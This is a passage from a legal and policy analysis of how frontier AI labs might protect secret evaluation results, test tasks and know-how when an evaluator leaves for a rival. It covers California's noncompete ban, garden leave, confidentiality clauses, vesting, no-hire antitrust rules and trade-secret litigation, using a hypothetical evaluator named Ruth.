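The law is less clear on shares that an employee receives only after staying for a set time. Labs rely on this arrangement to keep staff, and losing shares she has not yet earned is different from repaying money. But the definition of a penalty is broad, and an employee might argue that it covers a plan designed to punish departures, so labs should treat the question as open.

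An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker $5,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum is a small sum for a frontier lab, though one worker can sue on behalf of others in the same position. The lab loses more because the repayment term is void, so it can't recover a bonus of any size.

Morgan Lewis' *California Bans Stay or Pay Employment Clauses* (2025) calls the statute the most comprehensive of its kind. The statute is new, so many of its details are untested, and it applies only to contracts made since the start of 2026. An evaluator who accepted a bonus in 2025 may still have to repay it under the old terms. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, suggests that employers with fewer ways to keep employees may sue more often over trade secrets, but says it is too early to tell how much more often.

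### Buying the evaluator's shares

The most useful exception to section 16600 is for people who sell a business. LegalFina's *Section § 16600* explains that under section 16601, someone who sells a business's goodwill (the value of its reputation and customer relationships) or gives up their ownership in a company can agree not to start a similar business in certain areas. Without the exception, the owner of a popular restaurant could sell it, open another across the street the next day, and take the regular customers.

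A lab that bought a start-up specialising in cyber evaluations could probably use the exception to hold the founders to a noncompete, because they had been paid for a business that would be worth less if they immediately built another. The start-up's ordinary employees would remain free to leave for a competitor, unless they were also selling a real stake.

Many lab employees own shares in their employer, but a lab probably could not make a noncompete enforceable by selling each evaluator a few shares, requiring her to sell them back when she leaves, and attaching the noncompete to that sale. *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984) concerned a similar arrangement, in which a medical practice had a doctor buy a small stake that he had to give up on leaving. The California Court of Appeal treated the share purchase as a sham to get round section 16600 and refused to enforce the noncompete.

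It is well settled that courts apply the exception to a genuine sale by a founder but not to a token shareholding. Cases in between are uncertain. A head of evaluations who owned 2 per cent of a start-up and received millions of dollars when a lab bought it might be bound by a noncompete, depending on what she sold and whether the price included goodwill. Ruth, who sold a few employee shares to an investor, almost certainly would not be.

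### Agreeing to another state's law

Section 925 of the *California Labor Code* bars employers from requiring people who mainly live and work in California, as a condition of the job, to give up the protection of California law or to litigate claims that arise in California outside the state. An employee can have any such contract term set aside.

Subsection (e) removes this protection if the employee's own lawyer represented her in negotiating which court would hear a dispute or which state's law would apply. A lab could therefore invite a senior evaluator to hire a lawyer and negotiate a contract that is governed by Delaware law and includes a noncompete. The exception would not apply if only the company's lawyer explained the terms to her, or if her own lawyer dealt only with her pay.

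A Delaware judge accepted this argument in *NuVasive v. Miles* (2018), a dispute between a medical-device company and a former executive who had moved to a Californian competitor. The judge reasoned that California itself allows an employee with a lawyer to choose another state's law. But the ruling came more than five years before the 2024 amendments.

The argument is weaker now. Subsection (e) only makes section 925 inapplicable. It does not add an exception to section 16600, and the lab would still violate section 16600.1 by including the noncompete in the contract. The lab might win in Delaware and then face a claim from the same employee in California. A competent lawyer would also explain these problems to the evaluator, who would presumably want a lot of money before agreeing. The approach might work for one or two executives, but using it for a whole evaluation team would be expensive.

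### Courts outside California

An employer has the best chance of enforcing a noncompete against someone who has moved to California if it employed that person outside the state. In *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit let the sports-betting company DraftKings enforce such a noncompete.

Michael Hermalyn lived in New Jersey and worked for DraftKings, which is based in Massachusetts. He left for a similar job in Los Angeles with a subsidiary of Fanatics, a competitor. His DraftKings contract had a one-year noncompete and a clause choosing Massachusetts law. DraftKings sued in Massachusetts, and the judge barred him from competing with it anywhere in the United States for a year while the case continued.

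Hermalyn argued that California law should apply because he now lived and worked in California. To override the contract's choice of law, he had to show that enforcing it would violate a fundamental California policy, that California had a "materially greater" interest in the dispute than Massachusetts, and that California law would have applied if the contract had not specified another state's law. The appeals court rejected the second point and did not need to decide the others.

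His case was weaker because he had done none of his work for DraftKings in California, but had travelled to Massachusetts at least 25 times in two and a half years. It also counted against him that Massachusetts had passed its own detailed noncompete law in 2018. The judges concluded that both states had made considered choices, and that California's was not so much more important than Massachusetts's that it should override the contract.

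He then asked the court to at least let him work in California. The judges refused because online sports betting is illegal there and his customers would mostly be in other states. He could have competed with DraftKings across the rest of the country while working from Los Angeles. The same reasoning could apply to an AI evaluator, whose work in San Francisco may go into a model that people use everywhere.

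Jones Day's *Employer Prevails in First Test of California's Newest Noncompete Law* (2024) reports that the court in a parallel California case restricted Hermalyn's use of DraftKings' confidential information but put off deciding whether the noncompete was enforceable. California law therefore did not protect him in time, even though he was living in the state.

The result would probably be different for someone who had always worked in California. The First Circuit distinguished an earlier Massachusetts case, *Oxford Global Resources v. Hernandez* (2018), in which the employee had signed his contract, done his job and joined a competitor, all in California. The Massachusetts court applied California law even though his contract specified Massachusetts law. Ruth's situation in San Francisco is much closer to that employee's than to Hermalyn's.

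Even so, living in California is not a complete defence. The First Circuit also relied on *Down-Lite v. Altbaier* (2020), in which another federal appeals court applied Ohio law to a California resident because it did not think California's interest was materially greater than Ohio's. *Hermalyn* binds only the federal courts in most of New England and Puerto Rico, and it concerned a temporary order. Until the US Supreme Court or Congress settles the conflict, an evaluator who moves to California from another state can't be sure which law will apply to her.

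### Rules in other states

Labs with offices in several states face very different rules. Massachusetts allows noncompetes for many higher-level employees but normally limits them to a year. The limit rises to two years if the employee stole the employer's property or breached a fiduciary duty (a strict duty of loyalty). According to Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Denies Extraterritorial Effect of California Noncompete Law* (2024), the employer must also provide garden leave or something else of value that both sides agree on.

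In 2009, a Massachusetts legislator proposed a complete ban on noncompetes after venture capitalists told him that California's ban was a major reason for its success in technology. According to the First Circuit, business leaders said noncompetes were essential to protecting their ideas and promised to leave the state if the bill passed. The 2018 law was the eventual compromise.

Florida has moved in the opposite direction and now allows noncompetes of up to four years. New York has moved closer to California on repayment terms. In December 2025, its governor signed a bill similar to California's section 16608.

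In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, issued a rule banning most noncompetes nationwide, which would have made many of these differences irrelevant. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule across the country that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, after deciding that the commission had no power to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the question is still left to the states.

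A California lab might respond by moving its most sensitive evaluation work to Boston, though it would have to persuade its evaluators to move too. Evaluators there could sign noncompetes that Massachusetts courts would enforce. But if one of them later took a job in San Francisco, section 16600.5 would expose the lab to a lawsuit in California for trying to enforce the contract, even if a Massachusetts court had upheld it.

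### What a lab may still require

Section 16600 doesn't prevent a lab from barring current employees from competing with it. While Ruth works there, the lab can forbid her to advise a rival at weekends or build a competing product in her spare time. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), two employees had promised not to compete with their employer while they worked for it, but ran a competing business on the side. The California Court of Appeal held that section 16600 did not protect them.

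This duty ends when the job does, and Ruth can usually resign whenever she likes, so her lab can enforce garden leave only while she chooses to stay employed.

Confidentiality terms are easier to enforce than noncompetes. Littler, an employment law firm, cites older decisions that upheld them, including a 1987 ruling that agreements to protect an employer's proprietary information do not violate section 16600. More recent courts have been less willing to uphold these terms. In *AMN Healthcare* (2018), a court that struck down a promise not to recruit former colleagues also suggested that a confidentiality term would be invalid if it stopped people from doing their work. The ruling on recruitment also makes it harder for labs to stop a departing manager from taking her team along.

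The clearest warning is *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020). Richard Brown had worked for TGS, which used computers to exploit small price differences between shares. Littler's *California Court Overturns Arbitrator's Award* explains that he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he took the job. He later requested arbitration and attached information about the firm's profits and bonus calculations. The arbitrator found that disclosing that information broke the agreement.

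Brown argued that the agreement was in effect a noncompete. It defined confidential information so broadly that it covered practically anything he could use in securities trading, including things he might have known before he joined. The Court of Appeal agreed. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Broad Confidentiality Restriction Void As Illegal Non-Compete Provision* describes the terms as barring him from his field in perpetuity. Forbidding someone to use the knowledge a job requires has much the same effect as forbidding them to take the job.

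The arbitrator had thought it impossible to judge the terms without knowing what work Brown would do next. According to Seyfarth's *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020), the court rejected this view because the terms were void on their face. An evaluator could therefore challenge an overbroad agreement before applying for another job.

Littler thinks courts should confine the decision to its unusual facts, especially the highly specialised kind of trading involved. That would give an AI lab little reassurance, because evaluating models for dangerous capabilities is at least as specialised, and a broad definition could just as easily cover everything an evaluator does.

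Suppose Ruth's agreement covered "all information relating to the testing of AI models". She could not run an ordinary test at the rival without using some of that information, so a court would probably treat the clause as a noncompete. Limiting the clause to one year would not help much, since a one-year noncompete is void too.

A safer agreement would name the private test tasks, the unpublished results, the settings for the unreleased model and the known weaknesses in its safety filter. It would leave out Ruth's general skill and anything already public. She could keep all of those secrets and still do her new job. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California Supreme Court Expands Rights of Departing Employees*, a similar distinction applies to customers after *Edwards*. An employer can generally stop a former employee from soliciting its customers if the employee uses its trade secrets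 to do so, but not simply because they are its customers.

Elicitation methods are the hardest to write a clause for. A court is much more likely to enforce a clause covering a particular technique that Ruth's lab invented and kept secret than one covering "methods of eliciting model capabilities," which would include most of the work in her profession. But the secret technique and the general methods can be as hard to tell apart in a contract as they are under trade-secret law.

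A lab that drafts confidentiality provisions too broadly risks losing them entirely, because a court may not narrow them. In *Brown*, the court declared the provisions void instead of rewriting them to cover only real secrets. If that happened to Ruth's lab, the lab could lose its contractual protection for the weakness in the safety filter along with its claim to her general skill. It would then have to rely on trade-secret law, which might not cover the weakness.

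## Choosing among contract terms and other arrangements

A single noncompete clause would cover everything Ruth knows. Without one, her lab has to combine several weaker measures. Some are promises from Ruth, which work only if she keeps them. The more reliable ones don't depend on her cooperation, but the lab has to adopt most of them before she resigns.

### Confidentiality terms that name the secrets

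Every lab will want a confidentiality agreement, and after *Brown v. TGS Management* the hard part is making it specific enough. A lab can do this in two steps. When Ruth joins, she signs an agreement that names the kinds of secret it covers, such as private test tasks and unpublished results. When she leaves, the lab gives her a list of the particular secrets she knows, with a date or event that ends her duty to keep each one. For example, she must keep quiet about the simulated attack until the lab publishes the result, and about the filter until the lab has fixed it in every version still in use.

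Ruth doesn't have to sign anything when she leaves, so her duty of confidentiality has to come from the first agreement, and the list only tells her what that duty covers. End dates help the lab argue that it is protecting secrets rather than keeping her out of her profession. The list also helps Ruth, who will remember six items better than half a page of definitions. It shouldn't describe the secrets in full, or it would become a serious security risk itself. Reference numbers are enough if someone goes through them with her in person.

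Trade-secret law requires an employer to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but it does not specifically require a contract. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup therefore overstates the rule when it writes that secrets stay protected in California only if employer and employee have a properly worded agreement. Still, a lab that had never asked its evaluators for such an agreement would have trouble showing that its measures were reasonable.

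A promise deters more if someone is likely to notice a breach. Logs can reveal that an employee took files, though not always quickly. According to Mondaq, Waymo's records showed that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving cars, had downloaded more than 14,000 files in December 2015, shortly before he left. A forensic engineer did not identify the downloads until October 2016. A lab could avoid most of that delay by checking a departing employee's recent downloads on the day she resigns.

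Nothing comparable exists for remembered facts. The lab might first suspect a leak when a rival's system card describes a test much like its own. For written tasks, the lab can vary a harmless detail in each evaluator's copy, such as the name of a server, so that a copy found elsewhere can be traced to the person who received it. This won't catch someone who rewrites the task from memory.

### A long paid notice period

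*Garden Leave Provisions in Employment Agreements* (Steinmeyer and Rasnick, 2020), a practice note for employers, explains that an employee on garden leave still owes the employer a duty of loyalty and so can't help a competitor. The employer can cut off the employee's access to its systems during that time. In the United States the period is typically 30 to 90 days and rarely longer than six months. Ninety days would be enough for the result of Ruth's simulated attack.

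It is unsettled whether a California employer can hold someone to garden leave. The argument for allowing it is that section 16600 lets an employer forbid competition during employment, and a person on garden leave is still an employee. The argument against is that she does no work, so the arrangement has little purpose except to keep her away from rivals. Steinmeyer and Rasnick, who present garden leave as the gentler option, write that it "functions as a traditional non-compete period".

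Illinois's statutory definition of a noncompete expressly excludes paid notice periods, according to Krieg DeVault, another law firm. California's statute has no such exclusion. A court there could rule either way, but the lab's position looks weaker the longer the period lasts and the less work the employee has to do.

Even a valid clause wouldn't stop Ruth from resigning, because courts don't order people to keep working for an employer. If Ruth promised 90 days' notice and left after ten, the lab could stop paying her and perhaps claim damages for the missing notice. Those damages would be very small, because the lab had planned to give her no work during that time. To keep her from joining the rival for the other 80 days, the lab would need a court order restraining someone who no longer worked there, and a court would probably treat that as a noncompete.

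So in California garden leave works best as an offer. On the day Ruth resigns, the lab could propose to keep her on full pay until it publishes the result. If she earns $480,000 a year (an assumed figure), two months would cost $80,000, and the lab pays nothing if she refuses. It should pay her month by month so that she never has to repay anything. Some people would happily take two paid months off, but a rival that wants them sooner can offer more.

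In either case, the lab should cut her access to sensitive files at once. A lapse can hurt the lab if it later sues. Apple is suing OpenAI over hardware secrets that it says former employees took. According to Mondaq, OpenAI argues in its defence that Apple escorted staff leaving for competitors out of the building the day they gave notice, yet failed to disable one departing engineer's access to a document repository.

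### Shares, penalties and former colleagues

Labs commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that staff come to own them over time. Employees who leave lose any unvested shares, wherever they go next. This encourages them to stay, which keeps their files, facts and skill at the lab. If vesting cut yearly departures from 15 to 9 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten people who know a secret joins a main rival within a year would fall from 61 to 43 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody seems to have measured the effect on evaluators.

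A rival can cancel much of the effect of unvested shares by granting its own shares to replace those a researcher forfeits by leaving. If a whole team's shares vest on the same day, several people may wait for that day and then leave together, which is the worst pattern for the lab. The lab could make this less likely, at almost no expense, by staggering the vesting dates.

California may have postponed its ban on most repayment terms. Vaquill AI, a vendor's guide to the statutes, reports that a later bill, AB 1697, limits the ban to contracts made from 1 January 2027, which would exclude those made in 2026. A lab should check the official text before relying on this.

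A lab might prefer to let people keep their shares unless they join a competitor, because that would discourage the moves it worries about. But penalizing those moves makes the term unlawful. CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited* explains that California's section 16600 invalidates a penalty for joining a competitor as well as a ban on doing so. CalChamber mentions an exception for terms necessary to protect trade secrets, but the statute lists no such exception, and a lab that relied on one would risk a lawsuit over whether it exists.

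Courts may look at a term's practical effect as well as its wording. A JD Supra commentary on *Golden*, a federal appeals case, suggests that section 16600 could reach any term that creates a meaningful obstacle to an employee's next job, including some clawbacks. Forfeiting a million dollars of shares for joining a competitor would surely be such an obstacle.

Bans on recruiting former colleagues would help with group departures, but since *AMN Healthcare*, a California lab can't count on enforcing one after the person has left. While a manager still works there, her duty of loyalty lets the lab forbid her to recruit her team for a rival, but she can write to them the day after she leaves. If four evaluators followed her, the lab would easily notice but would have much more trouble proving who approached whom.

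### Reviewing what former staff publish

The American government has a stronger tool for people who leave with secrets. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He later published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it. The government sued, and conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

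In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Snepp, a former CIA agent, had broken a duty of trust by publishing his book without the agency's review, whatever the book contained. He had to hand over his profits, including an advance of about $60,000, and submit future writings to the agency. The majority reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the CIA, with its broader view, could have recognised as harmful. Similarly, an AI evaluator may not know that a harmless-looking detail completes something another team has found.

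A private lab can't copy the whole arrangement. The three dissenting justices compared Snepp's promise to a private employee's noncompete, which a court would enforce only if it were reasonable. The majority replied that private law meant to preserve competition had "no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director made under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources. A lab has no such duty, so that law applies to it in full. A lifelong promise to submit anything "relating to" AI testing would look a lot like the definition that the court struck down in *Brown*. Whistleblower law limits such promises further.

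The remedy would also be weak. Taking the profits is effective against an author with a publisher, but an evaluator who mentions a result in a meeting earns no royalties, and one who publishes research at a rival usually earns none either. The rival also wouldn't want to send its unpublished papers to a competitor for approval.

A lab can adopt a limited form of prepublication review. It can review papers by current staff, and it could ask former staff to send it any manuscript that draws on their work there, so it can check the manuscript against the list of named secrets. If the lab doesn't object within, say, three weeks, the author may publish, because a review with no deadline could become a way to suppress embarrassing findings. The Supreme Court noted that the CIA would have had to seek an injunction if it and Snepp had disagreed about a passage, and a lab should accept the same burden.

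### Screening by the new employer

Screening keeps a new hire away from work that overlaps with her former employer's secrets. Levandowski's case provides a model. He ended up running Uber's self-driving programme, and in May 2017 a judge barred him from working on its LiDAR, the laser sensors at the centre of the dispute, but not from working at Uber. The judge thought the order would cause Uber little hardship because Uber had just adopted the same restriction itself.

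A company hiring from a rival can protect the rival's confidential information without a court order. Mondaq recommends that companies have new hires acknowledge in writing that they must not bring or use a former employer's confidential information, and that they train managers never to ask for it. Apple alleges in its lawsuit that an OpenAI executive used Apple's internal code names in interviews to get information out of candidates. OpenAI opposes Apple's request for an injunction.

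A rival lab hiring an evaluator could also write and date its test plan before she arrives. If the plan already includes a simulated network attack, nobody can later claim that the idea came from her. The lab could then keep her off network tests until her old lab has published. These measures limit the use of facts she remembers, where contracts are weakest, but they can't limit the use of her skill, since that is what the rival is hiring her for.

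The old lab's main difficulty is that it can't see whether the screen is working. Waymo's settlement with Uber included an independent review of Uber's compliance, but Waymo had to sue to get it. A start-up may be unable to set up a screen if its new hire is the only person there who knows how to test a model's hacking ability.

The hiring lab is safer adopting screening on its own than agreeing on the details with the researcher's former lab, because section 16600 could also void an agreement between two competitors about what a person may work on.

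### Moving the team out of California

A lab can base its most sensitive evaluators in a state that enforces noncompetes. In Massachusetts, according to Krieg DeVault, an employer using garden leave must pay the former employee at least half their salary throughout the restriction, unless the two sides agree on other compensation. For a year-long restriction at the same assumed salary, that is $240,000 per leaver. If three of a lab's 20 evaluators (15 per cent) left each year, it would pay about $720,000 a year, which a frontier lab could easily afford.

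Persuading the team to move would cost far more, and some members would probably resign. Those who stayed with the lab would be three time zones from the people who build the models. Everyone in San Francisco who reads the team's results would still be free to join a rival, so the move would do little to keep know-how from rivals unless the lab also limited who sees the results.

Whether a noncompete is enforceable depends on the state. Steinmeyer and Rasnick (2026) list California, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota as states where almost all noncompetes are unenforceable. Wyoming has since banned most of them. A noncompete can also face a federal challenge in any state. McDermott's *The FTC’s strategy on noncompetes in 2026* explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still acts against individual noncompetes it considers anticompetitive.

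### Why labs can't agree not to hire

The obvious alternative is for the labs to promise not to hire one another's evaluators. Silicon Valley has already tried a version of this.

In a 2011 lawsuit, former technical staff accused Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other companies of agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. JURIST's *Apple, Google reach $415 million settlement in tech company hiring case* (2015) adds that the alleged agreements also required the companies to tell one another about job offers and not to raise an offer if the other side made a counteroffer. Insurance Journal's *Judge OKs $415M Settlement in Worker Suit Against Silicon Valley Giants* (2015) says the case relied largely on emails in which Steve Jobs of Apple, Eric Schmidt of Google and others set out their plans.

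*Judge Accepts $415 Million Settlement in High-Tech Anti-Poaching Case* (Needle, 2015) reports that the settlement affected about 64,000 workers, so it came to roughly $6,500 each before legal fees. The four companies had already promised the Department of Justice in 2010 to make no more anti-poaching agreements. The law firm Ogletree Deakins mentions that Facebook had allegedly refused to join. A similar pact among AI labs would have the same weakness, because evaluators could go to whichever lab stayed out.

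The DOJ and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) warn that companies competing for workers may commit a crime by agreeing not to recruit or hire them. This includes promises not to approach another company's workers first and promises to ask permission before hiring them. An agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten or never carried out.

Companies can also compete for workers without selling similar products, so a clause barring METR from hiring a lab's evaluators, or the lab from hiring METR's, could be unlawful too. Such clauses are easy to overlook in a contract for testing services. The Employer Handbook's *The FTC Continues Cracking Down on No-Hire Agreements* describes a case about clauses in customer and vendor contracts, and warns that not enforcing a clause is no defence.

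The guidelines date from the last days of the Biden administration, and the FTC's two Republican commissioners dissented. As of January 2026, however, the agencies had not withdrawn them and still treated no-hire agreements as potentially criminal, according to Wilson Sonsini. Prosecutors have had little success with criminal no-hire cases, and their first guilty verdict in any criminal labour-market case, in April 2025, was for wage-fixing. Other enforcers have had more success. California's attorney general obtained $500,000 from a cleaning company in a no-hire case brought partly under the state's noncompete law, and the European Commission fined two food-delivery companies €329 million for conduct that included a no-hire pact.

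A safety motive may not help labs much in defending a no-hire pact. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn nakedly anticompetitive agreements without weighing their benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A bare no-hire pact risks being condemned without that weighing. The federal guidelines allow a fuller analysis if the restraint is a subordinate part of a real collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. Two labs that lent each other evaluators for a six-week joint test might defend a promise not to hire each other's evaluators during the test, though they would still have to deal with section 16600.

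Labs that want more certainty can ask the DOJ to review a specific proposal in advance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the DOJ's antitrust division offered in September 2026 to meet any frontier lab with a concern, while the FTC's chairman was suspicious of a special exemption. A favourable review would only tell the labs what the DOJ intends to do and would not bind private plaintiffs. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology down. The agencies are also preparing new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* lists labour among the topics the guidance may cover.

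Sharing information about a hazard is legally much easier than restricting the person who knows about it. In 2014 the two agencies stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If Ruth's lab suspects that other companies' filters have the same weakness as its own, it could probably warn them and explain the fix. Once they had fixed the weakness, her knowledge of it would be harmless wherever she worked.

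### Fewer people who know

The measures so far are meant to influence what a departing employee does. The lab can also reduce the number of people who know a secret. The table uses the earlier assumption that each person who knows the secret has a 9 per cent chance of moving to a main rival in a year, independently of the others. The last column also assumes that one in ten of those who move passes the secret on.

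| Holders | Average number who move in a year | Chance that at least one moves in a year | Chance that at least one moves in two months | Chance of disclosure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 99% | 54% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 61% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 25% | 5% | 3% |

For a secret that lasts two months, like the simulated attack, cutting the number of people who know it from 50 to 10 brings most of the benefit, and the lab may reasonably stop there. For a secret that lasts a year, cutting the number from 10 to 3 lowers the chance that someone who knows it moves by almost as much as cutting it from 50 to 10, and excludes only 7 more people rather than 40. But those 7 are likely to need the information most.

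The main drawback is weaker checking. Suppose each person who sees a test result has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw in it, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning. By the same formula, the chance that somebody spots it is over 99 per cent with 50 people, 65 per cent with 10 and 27 per cent with 3. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a well-chosen expert is as useful as many casual readers. But a lab that shows a result to only three people could easily release a dangerous model because none of them noticed that the test was broken.

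Restricting access to results also slows work, because engineers who could have looked up a failed run have to ask for permission and may repeat the run instead. If only three people have access to a result and one leaves, the lab loses a third of the people who understand it.

Proposals for outside oversight would instead increase the number of people who hold the know-how. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give independent evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access to labs. Adding five such evaluators to ten existing holders would raise the yearly chance that at least one moves from 61 to 76 per cent, if the evaluators changed jobs at the same rate as the existing holders and went to the same places. An independent check is probably worth that added risk, but the lab should include the evaluators when it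 counts holders.

Separating results from methods has fewer drawbacks than cutting everyone off. The engineers who build a harness can work on a model with a code name and see only the runs they have to debug. A small group sees the overall scores and knows which model they belong to, but doesn't need to know how the engineers obtained them. The separation is never complete, because an engineer who debugs a run can see whether the model succeeded. But she may not know how often it succeeds or whether it is close to release.

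A lab can also replace its evaluation tasks, so that what former employees remember of them is less useful. If ten people know a task set and 15 per cent leave each year, someone leaves about every eight months, and replacing the whole set each time would take a great deal of work. It would take less work to replace only the tasks that the departing person wrote or graded, using reserve tasks that person never saw. New tasks make scores harder to compare over time, so the lab would also have to run an older model on them.

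All these measures have to start early. Removing Ruth from a mailing list on the day she resigns doesn't remove anything from her memory.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Available in California? | What it reaches | How a breach would show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement with named items | Yes | Files and facts | Download logs; rarely for facts | Keeping the list current |
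| Long paid notice period | As an offer; doubtful as an obligation | All three, by delay | She starts work elsewhere | Her salary |
| Shares that vest | Yes, in the usual form | All three, while she stays | No promise to break | Shares, which a rival can match |
| Loss of pay for joining a competitor | No | All three, by deterrence | She joins one | Lawsuits |
| Ban on recruiting colleagues | Doubtful once she has left | What her colleagues know | Several people follow her | Hard to prove; legal risk |
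| Review of publications | In a narrow form | Facts in print | She publishes without review | Delay, and possible misuse |
| Screening by the new employer | Yes, if it acts alone | Files and facts | Usually only the new employer can tell | Less use of the new hire |
| Basing the team elsewhere | No, only for staff outside California | All three, by delay | She starts work elsewhere | Relocation and some resignations |
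| No-hire agreement between labs | No | All three, by delay | A lab hires someone | Damages, possibly prosecution |
| Fewer holders | Yes | Files and facts | No promise to break | Slower work, weaker review |
| Results apart from methods | Yes | Mostly facts | No promise to break | Harder debugging |
| Replacing test tasks | Yes | Files and remembered tasks | No promise to break | New tasks, less comparable scores |

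### Ruth's departure, week by week

Suppose Ruth resigns on 1 March and plans to start at the rival on 15 March. Her lab will publish the result of the simulated attack on 1 May. The lab is already fixing the safety filter, so three things remain to consider: the result, the dozen private tasks and her general skill at elicitation.

On the first day, the lab cuts her access to everything she doesn't need to hand over her work and checks her recent downloads, which look normal. It offers to keep her on full pay until 1 May. She turns this down because the rival wants her in March, and the lab has no reliable way to make her accept. Before she leaves, someone goes through the list of named secrets with her. The lab also writes to tell the rival that she has confidentiality duties, taking care not to suggest that the rival shouldn't hire her.

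The tasks are the easiest to protect. Within two weeks, her lab replaces the dozen she worked on with tasks from its reserve. If she later reconstructs one of the old tasks and the rival trains its model on it, the lab's tests will still work. The rival could still gain a ready-made idea for a test, and only her promise and the rival's screening can prevent that.

The result depends much more on Ruth. Between 15 March and 1 May, she knows something that her new colleagues would love to know. The rival has her sign an acknowledgement and keeps her off network tests until May. In her second week, a colleague who doesn't know about the screen asks her over lunch whether the team should bother building a network simulation. A confident yes would probably reveal what she knows. Refusing to discuss this kind of test after talking freely about every other kind might reveal it too. Her safest course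 is to refuse from the first day to discuss any test her old team ran.

Her old lab would probably never learn of that conversation. If the rival announced a network simulation in April, the lab could not tell whether Ruth had prompted it unless a dated test plan showed that the rival had planned it before the conversation.

In Ruth's third week at the rival, an evaluation run fails. She reads the transcript, sees that a tool is returning far too much text, and trims the output. The model then completes the task, and the rival now has a more accurate test. Ruth relied on her habit of looking in the right place, and used no file, named secret or result from her old lab. Once she had decided to leave, no lawful measure in California could have stopped her from using that habit.

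## Going to court over a departing researcher

Suppose that on 1 April, two weeks after Ruth joins the rival, her old lab suspects that she has told her new colleagues about the simulated attack. The lab can sue her, the rival or both. A trial would come too late, so the lab would first ask a judge for a temporary order. Federal judges generally grant one only to a party that is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. They also weigh the hardship to the other side and the public interest.

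To show that it would probably win, the lab has to identify a trade secret and prove that it took reasonable measures to guard it. It also needs evidence that Ruth or the rival improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret, or is about to. The danger to the public would probably count only when the judge weighs the public interest, so it could not make up for a lack of evidence of a leak.

### When an employee knows too much

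Without that evidence, the lab might argue that Ruth can't help using what she knows. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may keep someone from a job for that reason.

*PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) made the doctrine famous. William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, had accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold competing drinks. A federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, reasoning that he would inevitably rely on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. That reasoning would fit Ruth well, since she is doing nearly the same work for a direct competitor and knows an unpublished result.

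A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), which concerned a sales executive who had moved between lock makers. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* quotes the court's objection that the result would be "an injunction restricting employment". Under the doctrine, an employer could get a judge to impose the noncompete that section 16600 stops it from putting in a contract.

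Employers have tried to bring the doctrine back under other names. In *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), a company had no evidence that its former vice president had misused anything, so it hired a clinical psychologist, who gave the opinion that, neurologically, the man "cannot do anything but use" the company's information in such a similar job. The psychologist may have been right, just as Ruth can't forget how to read a failed run, but the judge excluded the opinion as irrelevant because the court wanted evidence of what the man had done.

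A similar limit applies nationally under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which has let companies bring trade-secret claims under federal law since 2016. According to Mondaq, an injunction under the Act may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". A judge can put conditions on the job, such as keeping the person off one project, but must base them on "evidence of threatened misappropriation and not merely on the information the person knows".

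The Act also forbids orders that conflict with state laws against restraints on trade, so a lab can't use a federal claim to avoid California's rule. In states that accept inevitable disclosure, an employer can still sue under state law, as PepsiCo did in Illinois.

### xAI and the engineer with the files

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how much such cases depend on evidence of copying. Both came before Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, and concerned the same group of departures.

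xAI brought the first against Xuechen Li, one of its earliest engineers, who had helped to train its chatbot Grok. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) sets out the allegations. Li accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares in July 2025. On the day of the second sale he allegedly copied trade secrets to his own devices, and three days later he resigned. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted it in writing with his lawyer present.

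xAI sued on 28 August, claiming among other things that Li had broken his confidentiality agreement and misappropriated its secrets. Five days later it had a temporary order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list every place where he had ever stored them. Until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was gone, he could have no role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and could not even discuss the subject with their staff.

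For an engineer who trains chatbots, that restriction is close to a noncompete. But the judge imposed it on evidence of copying, and it would end once xAI confirmed that the files were deleted. This gave xAI some control over how long Li stayed out of work. A separate paragraph barred him from using or disclosing xAI's confidential information, but nothing in the order would have kept him from the job because of what he remembered.

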